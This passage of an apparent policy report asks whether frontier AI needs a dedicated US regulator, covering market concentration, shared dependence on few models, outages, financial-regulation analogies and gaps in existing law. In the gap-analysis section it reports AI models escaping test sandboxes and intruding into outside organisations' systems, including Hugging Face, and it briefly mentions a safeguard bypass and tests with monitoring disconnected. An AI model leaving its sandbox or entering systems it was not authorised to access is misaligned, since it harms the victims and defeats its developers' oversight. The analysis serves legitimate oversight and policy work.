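There is less support for the claim that an extra user costs little. Anthropic had revenue of $4.5 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI infers from press reports that running models for customers cost $2.7 billion, or 60 cents per dollar of revenue. By contrast, another copy of a word processor costs its maker almost nothing. Size still helps, because the $4.1 billion Anthropic spent on training that year did not depend on its number of customers. Training cost 91 cents per dollar of revenue, but the same spending would be only 9 cents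 per dollar with ten times the revenue. However, developers keep spending more on the next model, so a company keeps this advantage only if its sales grow faster than its training costs.

Vipra and Korinek thought the first companies in the market would have a strong advantage as long as they kept investing. OpenAI had the earliest success and invested heavily, but its share of business use fell from 50% in 2023 to 25% by mid-2025, according to National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*. Only 11% of teams had changed supplier in the previous year, so Anthropic probably overtook OpenAI mainly by winning new spending, which had more than doubled in six months.

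Vertical integration has developed much as predicted. Cloud partners own nearly all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, and several also sell the two developers' models. Google rents chips to Anthropic while competing with it. Frontier developers, in turn, compete with their own customers. Menlo estimates that annual sales of the developers' coding tools grew from $1 billion to $24 billion within a year. Sales of independent coding tools still grew 2.9-fold, to $10 billion, so the developers haven't yet driven those customers out.

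The frontier market is still an oligopoly rather than a natural monopoly. Its leader has changed at least once, and prices are falling fast. Kharazian found that the average price per million tokens fell by 21% in a single month. It isn't obvious that policymakers should want more competition. Vipra and Korinek pointed out that rivalry can push developers to release models sooner and spend less on safety, whereas a dominant company has more reason to take account of the damage an accident would do. Breaking up the leading developers might therefore lead to fairer prices but also more dangerous models.

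### How far the followers trail

Open-weight models are the best evidence against concentrated development. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put them about three months behind the best models in October 2025. In May, Epoch AI reported that the lag had averaged four months since January 2026, and that the gap in capability was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag in skills useful for hacking was six to seven months in October 2026.

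The choice of tests affects these estimates. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. One likely reason is that developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so the secret tests are probably the better guide to how a model performs on unfamiliar questions.

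Three open-weight releases in late 2026 strengthened the competition. Mistral, based in Paris, released the trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, as The Next Web reported. Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. A month later it led all open-weight models on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). On 1 December, Amazon released Ergo, which passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%, according to The Rundown AI. A company with enough money and chips can evidently get close to the frontier, and gains in training efficiency may make this cheaper, but none of the three releases shows that a newcomer can reach it.

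The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China reported on 20 November that American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models and that much of this use is hard to track. Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding platform Cursor (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Chinese models help Airbnb with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and DoorDash has used 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid any Chinese developer.

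By contrast, Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that in June 2026 only 5.8% of businesses that spend on AI used platforms offering many developers' models. It treats that share as a rough proxy for the use of Chinese models. The two accounts are compatible, because Ramp's proxy would miss a company that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines.

The committees also found that much of the Chinese developers' apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, which can be done by training a new model on an older one's answers. If the committees are right, some of the followers would fall further behind once the American leaders stopped releasing their best models, and it would be a mistake to count them as independent developers at the frontier. The followers also have less money for the next model. Epoch estimates that China's six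 leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

How much a regulator can do about a dangerous capability depends greatly on whether it is new. Only a few developers can build the most capable model of the day, but many more can soon match what it does. In October 2026, Epoch used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 to turn public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users' computers into working attacks, at about $1,000 each. An agency with authority over the leading American developers could have delayed such a capability or warned browser makers about it in advance, but it could not have kept the capability from anyone once the open-weight model was released.

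Frontier development in December 2026 is therefore concentrated enough to regulate, but an order to the leading developers would contain a new danger for only about four to ten months. That is easily enough time for the thirty-day government review in the June 2026 order and for most software repairs, but not for replacing a power grid's control systems. If that period fell to a few weeks, a regulator of frontier developers would have little time to act usefully, even if there were very few developers.

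### A single national project

Frontier development would be most concentrated if the government brought it into a single national project. In its 2024 report to Congress, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. It also proposed multi-year federal contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that some form of government project would exist by 2027 or 2028. He expected the core researchers to move to a secure site and thought the companies might work for the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

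Supporters of a single project hope it would protect its models better from theft and end the race among American companies. The research group Forethought disputed this in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), arguing that a single project might intensify the race with China and would give very few people an extraordinary amount of power.

An agency designed to regulate private developers would have the wrong tools for a federal AI project. A fine would only move money from one federal account to another. A corrective order would put the agency in conflict with a project that the president wanted and might be running personally. Secrecy would keep most of the evidence from courts and journalists. The agency would probably also have to recruit its experts from the project it was meant to inspect.

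The United States has had this problem with nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Commission made the weapons, promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave civilian regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The weapons plants stayed outside the new regulator's authority and mostly supervised their own safety. In 1988, after serious contamination at several plants, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose experts can inspect the plants and make recommendations. The energy secretary may reject a recommendation but must respond to it publicly.

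A similar board could inspect a national AI project and report to Congress, which can cut off its funding. This check would be much weaker than a regulator's control over a private company, at a time when a single developer would matter most. Congress would also have to decide whether a law on frontier developers covers federal projects and their contractors. If it doesn't, a company might escape the regulator by moving its most dangerous work into a government programme.

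## Judging whether the economy depends on a few models

The second condition, common dependence, holds when organisations across the economy rely on the same few models for work they could not easily do another way. It needs its own test because the number of developers does not show how customers use the models. If only three companies could build frontier models but businesses used them mostly to draft marketing emails, a fault in one model would do little more than delay some emails. A cheap model two years behind the frontier, however, might be checking prescriptions in thousands of pharmacies, and a regulator that examined only frontier models would miss that dependence.

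### The arithmetic of shared failure

When many firms rely on the same AI model, a single fault can disrupt them all at once. Suppose ten firms use AI and each faces a 1% chance of a serious model fault on any given day. If they use ten independent models, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which is effectively zero. If they all use one model, the chance is 1%, or about once every hundred days.

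The expected number of failures is 0.1 per day in both cases (10 × 0.01). Over 1,000 days, each firm fails on about ten days in either case. A regulator that examines one firm at a time therefore sees no difference.

The shared model causes trouble on fewer days, ten in 1,000, but all ten firms fail on each of them. With independent models, at least one firm has a fault on about 96 days in 1,000, but two or more do on only about four of those days. If the harm from each failure adds up, as with late emails, the two arrangements are equally bad. But if the firms are hospitals that take each other's patients when a system breaks down, ten failing at once is much worse than ten failing on separate days.

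How much a second supplier helps depends greatly on whether its model fails for the same reasons as the first one's. If five firms use one model, five use another, and each model fails on 1% of days, unrelated faults would make all ten firms fail together about once in 10,000 days, or 27 years. But if a fault in one model coincides with a fault in the other 30% of the time, all ten fail together on 0.3% of days (0.01 × 0.3), or about once every 11 months.

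This calculation treats faults as accidents, but an attacker who has found a flaw such as the hidden-text trick can choose when to exploit it, and can do so at every firm that runs the model.

### What sharing an algorithm does to decisions

Researchers call shared reliance on one algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", after the planting of a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that it can do harm even when the algorithm doesn't fail. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate ranking from a common vendor. The firms choose in random order, and the second hires the highest-ranked candidate left on its list. If both use the vendor's ranking, the second firm gets the vendor's second choice. If the second firm makes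 its own ranking, it judges the remaining candidates independently and may correct the vendor's mistakes.

Kleinberg and Raghavan studied a model with two hiring firms. They proved that, under two fairly mild conditions, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than the firms' own judgement but leads to worse hires overall when both firms use it than when neither does. Each firm would still do better to use it, whatever the other does. The loss disappears if the algorithm is good enough, since a perfect ranking would give the firms the two best candidates. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated the largest possible loss in another model of hiring and concluded that firms' use of the same algorithm does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that model.

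A second worry is that every system will reject the same people. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Picking on the Same Person* by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems erred independently. Systems trained on the same data generally failed the same people more often. Sharing a foundation model gave mixed results, and in the image tests, systems built on a shared model were less alike in their failures than systems trained from scratch. The experiments were small and used models that are now very old.

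Much better data came from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 4.2 million applications that pymetrics scored for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten, which is more than chance would produce. In a simulation, applicants had to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. An earlier experiment, which sent 83,000 applications to 108 large firms, found no such pattern.

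Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture raises the risk of exclusion and warn against arguing from a quick comparison with crops. The pymetrics results are evidence against their view of exclusion in one market, although pymetrics trained separate models for its clients from similar game data rather than using one foundation model for all of them. The results also illustrate the arithmetic, because no single employer could have noticed the pattern in its own records. But they make a weak case for an AI agency, because employment regulators could examine hiring across employers.

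### Whether different developers' models fail alike

If models from different companies make the same mistakes, buying from several companies gives less protection than it seems to. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. In a set of 71 models the figure was 60%, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong answers. In a set of 349 models it was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

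Two models from the same company agreed on errors only slightly more often than models from different companies, by about 2 percentage points in the smaller set. Accuracy mattered more, and the more accurate two models were, the more similar their mistakes, even when different companies had built them. The questions may partly explain this, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others and capable models tend to choose the more plausible ones.

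Kim and colleagues also simulated employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants. When 20 employers used 20 different models, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen independently at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so not all of the gap is error. When applicants could also choose among offers, they ended up with employers they liked better if every firm used the same model, because successful applicants had more offers to choose from.

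Later studies have produced conflicting results on how similar the leading models are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they move together perfectly. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which used 62 tasks, found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's errors and an average of 0.90 among a group of other models.

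The supplier's name is therefore a poor guide to how much protection a second model gives. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Google Gemma model and an Alibaba Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models write and used this to pick groups of five dissimilar models. When the five voted, the groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups picked without the measure. That reduction is useful but too small to make shared failures rare.

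These studies are about wrong answers. A company's servers can break down without affecting a rival's, so a second supplier probably protects much better against an outage than against an error that both models make.

### How far businesses depend on AI

Estimates of how many businesses use AI vary widely. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share at 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* put it at 24.6% by early October, and at 27.6% in health care and social assistance. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, used the same survey to calculate a share of 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees. Figures from before November 2025 are not comparable, because the bureau broadened its question that month from AI used to produce goods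 or services to AI used in any business function.

By contrast, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, found that 69% of firms used AI. Yet the executives averaged only an hour and a half of use a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found, using Census data from around the start of 2026, that 57% of firms with AI used it in three or fewer business functions. At that time, most firms could probably have managed without AI for a day.

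Some businesses and departments depend on AI much more than others. Kharazian found that in October 2026 the median business among Ramp's customers spent $16.32 per employee per month on AI, while the median business in the top 1% spent about $10,200. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. The share from customer service and support rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3%. A long failure would therefore hit software development first, and the public might soon notice it in call centres too.

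Indirect dependence is harder to see. According to the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), Ramp's figures leave out free tools and AI features built into other software. A clinic that has never paid an AI company may still rely on Claude or GPT through its patient-records software. The clinic might not know which model the software uses, or that the pharmacy next door relies on the same one.

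### Several suppliers and the ability to switch

Most large companies now use more than one developer's models. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* reports that 81% of executives in the Andreessen Horowitz survey said they were testing or using models from at least three families, up from 68% the year before. The login company Okta found that most of its enterprise customers used more than one AI platform in June 2026. The monitoring company Datadog found that 69% of companies ran three or more models (Knowles, 2026, *Companies spread AI across multiple models amid failures*), but a company's models could all come from one supplier.

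A company that uses two AI suppliers may still have no backup for either. A bank that uses Claude to write software and GPT to answer customers, for example, depends on both models. GPT is a backup for Claude only if the bank has already set it up and tested it for writing software.

How quickly a firm can switch models depends mostly on how well it has prepared. A company that sends its requests through a gateway, software that can pass them to any of several models, may need only minutes. A hospital that has to check a new model's advice before relying on it might need weeks. The number of teams that change supplier in a normal year is small, but it is a poor guide to how many could do so in an emergency. Firms may also all try to switch at once, and other developers might not have enough spare chips to serve them. According to the FRED Blog, more of Ramp's businesses pay Anthropic than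 any other developer in the index, and Anthropic's rivals might be unable to take on its customers within hours.

### What recent outages did

On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed at about the same time. Outages are common, but *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) noted that it is unusual for all three to go down together. Americans filed more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT alone (Tiwari, 2026, *Global AI Blackout*). *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (Xinhua, 2026) gives the companies' explanations. OpenAI had a routing error that lasted about half an hour, followed by a second period of errors. Anthropic reported an infrastructure problem. An outage at SpaceXAI's computing centre in Memphis disrupted some Grok services for about three and a half hours, and the company apologised to its "impacted compute partners".

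Nobody has publicly confirmed a common cause, and it may have been a coincidence. But the apology shows that a failure at one company's data centre can affect other companies too. A firm that keeps a second model as a backup should therefore check whether both models run in the same data centre.

Two outages in November were more ordinary. On the 23rd, Claude Fable, Opus, Sonnet, Haiku and Mythos all produced errors for up to 1 hour 18 minutes, including for businesses that connect their own software to the models, according to IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026). Spreading work over three Claude models would not have protected a company. Two days later, some users had trouble with ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex for 4 hours 24 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026).

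The reports describe failed requests and lost access, which suggests that few essential services yet stop working when a model goes down. However, an outage is the easiest kind of shared failure to handle, because everyone notices it within minutes and the developer wants to end it. A model that gives subtly wrong drug doses could go unnoticed for weeks. A model can also become unavailable for legal reasons that engineers cannot fix, as two of Anthropic's did in June 2026.

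### How finance handles the same problem

In September 2008 the near-collapse of the insurer AIG threatened many of the world's largest banks at once, because AIG had promised to cover their losses on mortgage investments. Congress responded in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 by creating the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary. The council can designate a nonbank financial company as systemically important if its distress or activities could threaten the country's financial stability. Designation requires a two-thirds vote that includes the secretary's, and it places the company under the Federal Reserve's supervision.

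The council designated AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife in 2013 and 2014. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a federal judge struck down its designation, partly because the council had not considered the cost to the company. By the end of 2018 the council had lifted the other three designations.

Dodd-Frank also covers clearing houses and payment systems, and the council designated eight of them in 2012. Such institutions are a closer match for AI developers because the main concern is how many others use them. The Options Clearing Corporation, for example, guarantees trades in every stock option listed on an American exchange.

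Britain and the European Union go further by covering technology companies that supply financial firms. Under a 2023 law, the British Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Financial regulators can then set rules for the services the supplier provides to the industry. The rules took effect in January 2025, but a year later the Treasury had not designated any suppliers.

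The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires every bank, insurer and investment firm it covers to keep a register of its technology contracts. The register records which contracts support critical functions and how easily the firm could replace each supplier. In November 2025, European authorities used these registers to designate 19 suppliers as critical, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

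The European criteria would suit AI well, since they cover who relies on a supplier, for what, and whether anyone could replace it. The register would be even more useful, because no American authority can say which hospitals, banks and water companies rely on which models. Financial regulators already have a list of the firms they license and can order those firms to file, but an AI agency would have to get its information from many sector regulators or from the developers, who know their direct customers but not always the customers' customers. Nobody has a complete list of who runs an open-weight model.

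Designation is also slow. The council took more than a year to designate MetLife, and a developer may release several models in that time, so Congress would do better to have an agency designate developers rather than individual models. Banks can hold capital to absorb losses, but there is no equivalent reserve against wrong answers. The closest substitute is a tested backup, which may make the same mistakes. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found a related problem in simulated financial markets, where AI agents with shared habits created a risk that did not average out across the group.

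### A checklist for the condition

On the public evidence of December 2026, common dependence holds for much of software development but is unproven for essential services such as hospitals, payments and water. A regulator could settle the matter, and repeat the exercise every year, by asking six questions about each widely used model:

1. Which essential services would stop or go wrong within a day if the model failed? Work that can wait until tomorrow does not count.
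2. How many providers of each service rely on the model, including those that get it through other companies' software? Surveys of AI spending can't answer this, but a register like the EU's could.
3. Could the remaining providers cover for the ones that fail? If every hospital in a city can take 20% more patients than usual, the city can cope when one equal-sized hospital in six fails, but no more than that.
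4. Could users switch before serious harm occurs? Only a drill can show this, and it should include many users switching at once.
5. Would the replacement fail too? The regulator should check for shared data centres and give both models the same difficult cases, to see whether they make the same mistakes.
6. Do the answers point to danger in several sectors? If only hospitals are at risk, health regulators may be able to deal with it. The condition is met when one model's failure would overwhelm essential services in several sectors and their users have no replacement that would work in time.

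## Finding what existing agencies and laws cannot do

However concentrated the market is, a new agency would be redundant if officials could already do its job with the powers they have. A gap analysis checks this by listing each power that reaches a model developer, asking the same questions about all of them, and trying the list on real events. Three questions matter most for advanced AI:

1. Can officials inspect a developer's work before it harms anyone?
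2. Can they get access to a model that the developer has not released?
3. Can they order the developer to stop?

Only a legal right of access counts here, because a developer that lets officials in voluntarily can change its mind, and it is most likely to do so when it has something to hide.

### A map of existing powers

The FTC has the widest reach. Its statute bans deceptive practices, such as advertising a safeguard that doesn't exist. It also bans unfair practices, which cause or are likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. The commission can order companies to file reports without suspecting them of anything, as it did in January 2024 when it ordered Anthropic, OpenAI and their cloud partners to provide information about their investment deals. This is probably the closest thing in federal law to a general power to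 inspect a frontier developer before any harm occurs, but the commission can use it only to obtain documents, not to test a model.

Sector regulators already regulate AI uses within their sectors. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023) lists eight federal bodies that do so, including the FDA for medical devices, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau for consumer financial products, and the SEC for brokers and investment advisers. The FDA can keep a device off the market until it has reviewed the evidence, but a general model isn't a medical device unless somebody sells it for a medical purpose. Bank regulators can go a little further, because a 1962 law lets them examine companies that perform services for banks. They could ask an AI supplier about its outage plans, but the law gives them no general authority over how the supplier trains its models.

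The Commerce Department can act fastest because it can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes an export licence requirement immediately and without public comment. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security.

The remaining powers are mostly used after something has gone wrong. Prosecutors can charge hackers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, victims can sue, and state attorneys general can enforce their states' consumer and privacy laws.

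| Power | What it reaches at a model developer | Inspection before harm | Access to unreleased models | Order to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | False claims and practices that injure consumers | Documents and reports | No right to test them | Yes, after a case or settlement |
| FDA | Models sold for medical use | Yes, for devices that need approval | Only as part of a device | For the device, not the general model |
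| Financial regulators | Use by financial firms, and some services to banks | Yes, at the firms they supervise | No | For the firm's use, not the model |
| Commerce export controls | Transfers of technology to foreigners | No | No | Yes, within hours, but on disputed legal grounds |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Intentional unauthorised access | No | No | Only through a court |
| Liability suits | Careless conduct that injures someone | No | Only as evidence in a lawsuit | Rarely, through a court |
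| State attorneys general | Breaches of state consumer and privacy law | By subpoena, if they suspect a breach | Only as evidence in an investigation | Through a court |
| California's SB 53 | Safety plans and serious incidents | Published plans and summaries of risk assessments | No | No |
| Federal voluntary review | Models that developers choose to submit | With the developer's consent | With the developer's consent | No |

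No row has an unqualified yes in all three columns. The access column has the fewest yes entries, since nobody in government can demand to test a frontier model simply because it might be dangerous.

### First test: models that entered outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, could hack. It had reduced their safeguards for the test. The models left the test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *AI Gone Rogue*, an analysis by three lawyers at Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), reports that the models took about 17,000 actions there in less than two days. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to the test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's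 AI Law*.

Anthropic then reviewed its own records and found three incidents in more than 141,000 test runs, according to *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026). The company later disclosed a fourth. Two of the first three victims had not noticed anything. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Models from Google and Meta have also entered outside systems.

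The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the obvious law to apply. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) pointed out that a person who knowingly did what the models did would have committed a crime. But the act's main offences require someone to access a computer intentionally and without authorisation. Prosecutors cannot charge a model, so they would have to find that intent in a person or company. In many of the reported cases, nobody had asked the model to break into a real company, according to *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026).

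Cohen and colleagues see a way around this in a clause on recklessness. They argue that a developer that switches off a model's safeguards and leaves it some connection to the outside world may be recklessly disregarding a known risk. But the clause covers a person who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and then recklessly causes damage. Because the access must be intentional, a prosecutor would still have to show that somebody at the developer meant a model to enter the victim's system, or persuade a court to stretch the word "intentionally".

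The precedents are of limited help because both defendants meant their software to reach other people's machines. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose program had copied itself across university, government and military computers without further direction from him. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court let a case go ahead against a carmaker whose remote software update had allegedly damaged a car. OpenAI and Anthropic meant their models to attack practice targets, and no court has yet decided whether that difference matters. The same uncertainty affects victims who sue under the act, because they can sue only if someone violated it.

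The June executive order on AI security doesn't solve the problem either. It directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to hack, but a president cannot change the elements of a crime. Congress could, and Senator Josh Hawley has suggested making developers criminally liable for what their agents do. That would fix the problem with the intent requirement without a new agency, but it would still apply only after a break-in.

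Victims could also sue for negligence, which requires no intent. They would have to show that the developer failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm, and each new incident makes the next one easier to call foreseeable, according to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. Some courts may refuse claims for purely financial losses, and victims who have not noticed an intrusion will not sue.

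State officials appeared to move faster than federal law enforcement. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general, all Republicans, wrote to OpenAI that it might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws. They told it to preserve its records and asked it to stop testing its models' advanced hacking skills until it could show that it could do so safely. Three weeks later the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena.

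California's attorney general has also opened an investigation, with the unusual advantage of binding security commitments from OpenAI. The company accepted them in 2025 in return for the state's approval of its corporate restructuring, which it needed, and they include an internal committee that reviews each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico. The commitments apply only to OpenAI, while California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to all large developers but did not require OpenAI to report the incident. According to KQED, the law requires developers to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

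The existing powers did poorly on all three questions. The attorneys general cited press reports of earlier warning signs at OpenAI, including tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected, but no official had a standing right to inspect the company for them. One of the models was unreleased, and no agency could demand to examine it. When the attorneys general wanted the tests to stop, they could only ask or go to court. An inspector might have missed the flaw in OpenAI's test environment, as OpenAI's own engineers did. The case for inspection is stronger for the connection error at Anthropic, because checking whether a supposedly isolated system can reach the internet is fairly routine.

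### Second test: the interventions of June 2026

A month before the Hugging Face incident, the government had shown it could stop a frontier model. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Because the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

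The government and Anthropic gave very different accounts of the danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the government's account, as David Sacks told it. Sacks said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a way around Fable's safeguards that would make the model usable as a cyber weapon. According to him, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused.

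Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, and that the technique had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt all new releases. It still said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

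Outsiders cannot settle the technical dispute because the government never published its evidence, but the legal dispute is easier to follow. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that a customer who types a question and reads the answer has received any technology, because the customer never sees the model's weights or code. The government might reply that a rival can ask a model enough questions to train a copy on its answers. But the same rules exclude compiled software, even though people can also reverse-engineer it with effort.

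The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter covered nearly all foreigners. Rozenshtein finds the government's authority plausible, and clearest for the weights themselves. But he notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. One company sued over the order on 23 June.

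In late June the government let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, under what Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) called an "ad hoc regulatory regime". It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks and to cooperate with the government. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile.

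The government itself had caused a shared failure that lasted 18 days. Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to find every internal tool that used the two models and switch it to another, and warned that the replacement might need its own checks first. A power to stop a widely used model therefore needs to include intermediate measures, such as ordering a fault fixed by a deadline or restricting one dangerous function. Export law offers only crude versions of these measures. As the R Street Institute observed, the directive would not have prevented an American from asking the model a question and sending the answer abroad.

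According to Roytburg and Nolan (2026), the administration asked OpenAI, but did not order it, to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of customers whom the government had cleared. OpenAI complied but objected, writing in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer systems.

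The general release followed on 9 July. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with officials and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive" (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026)). But a White House official said the government had not approved anything, since no approval was necessary (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026)). Both companies thought the interventions were excessive for the problems officials had found (Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*).

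The voluntary route seems to have worked reasonably well within its scope. Officials saw an unreleased model, and OpenAI changed it. But on the day of the release, by Cohen and colleagues' account, GPT-5.6 Sol and the stronger model got out of their test environment at OpenAI. Officials had spent weeks on what customers might do with the model but had no comparable role in how the company tested it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the voluntary framework might also define covered models too narrowly or allow too little time for review.

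Commerce might have been able to use its export powers against the July tests by barring foreign employees from handling the weights, but a team of American citizens could have continued the same test. The government therefore had a quick way to withdraw a product from the public, with great disruption to its users, but no comparable way to halt a dangerous experiment inside a laboratory.

### The case for relying on existing bodies

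Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025, argued that existing laws have no exception for AI. Fraud is illegal whether a person or a model writes the advertisement, and the commission brought cases under existing law, including one against DoNotPay, which had promised a "robot lawyer". Her argument passes both tests for deception. The FTC can act if a developer falsely tells customers that it isolates its tests.

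The argument is weaker for dangers that a developer hasn't lied about, and it also depends on who runs the FTC. In 2024 the FTC reached a settlement with Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, on the theory that supplying such a tool was itself unlawful. Andrew Ferguson dissented, and in December 2025, when he was chairman, the FTC set the order aside. An FTC that rejects that theory is unlikely to treat a model's capacity for hacking as a violation in itself.

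IBM's Christina Montgomery wanted Congress to make "every agency an AI agency". In *Why a single AI regulator just won't work*, published in The Hill, she argued that a new AI agency would lack the Federal Railroad Administration's knowledge of railways, take years to set up, and complicate jurisdictions that already overlap. She proposed giving existing agencies more money and AI experts, and creating a central group of specialists, without regulatory powers, to advise them.

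This is persuasive for railways, cars and loans, where neither test counts against it. But Montgomery's premise was that AI creates risk at the point where it touches people, and the models that entered Hugging Face were not yet performing any service for the public, such as driving a train or approving a loan. No sector regulator was therefore responsible for them, and giving each agency more AI experts would not have changed that.

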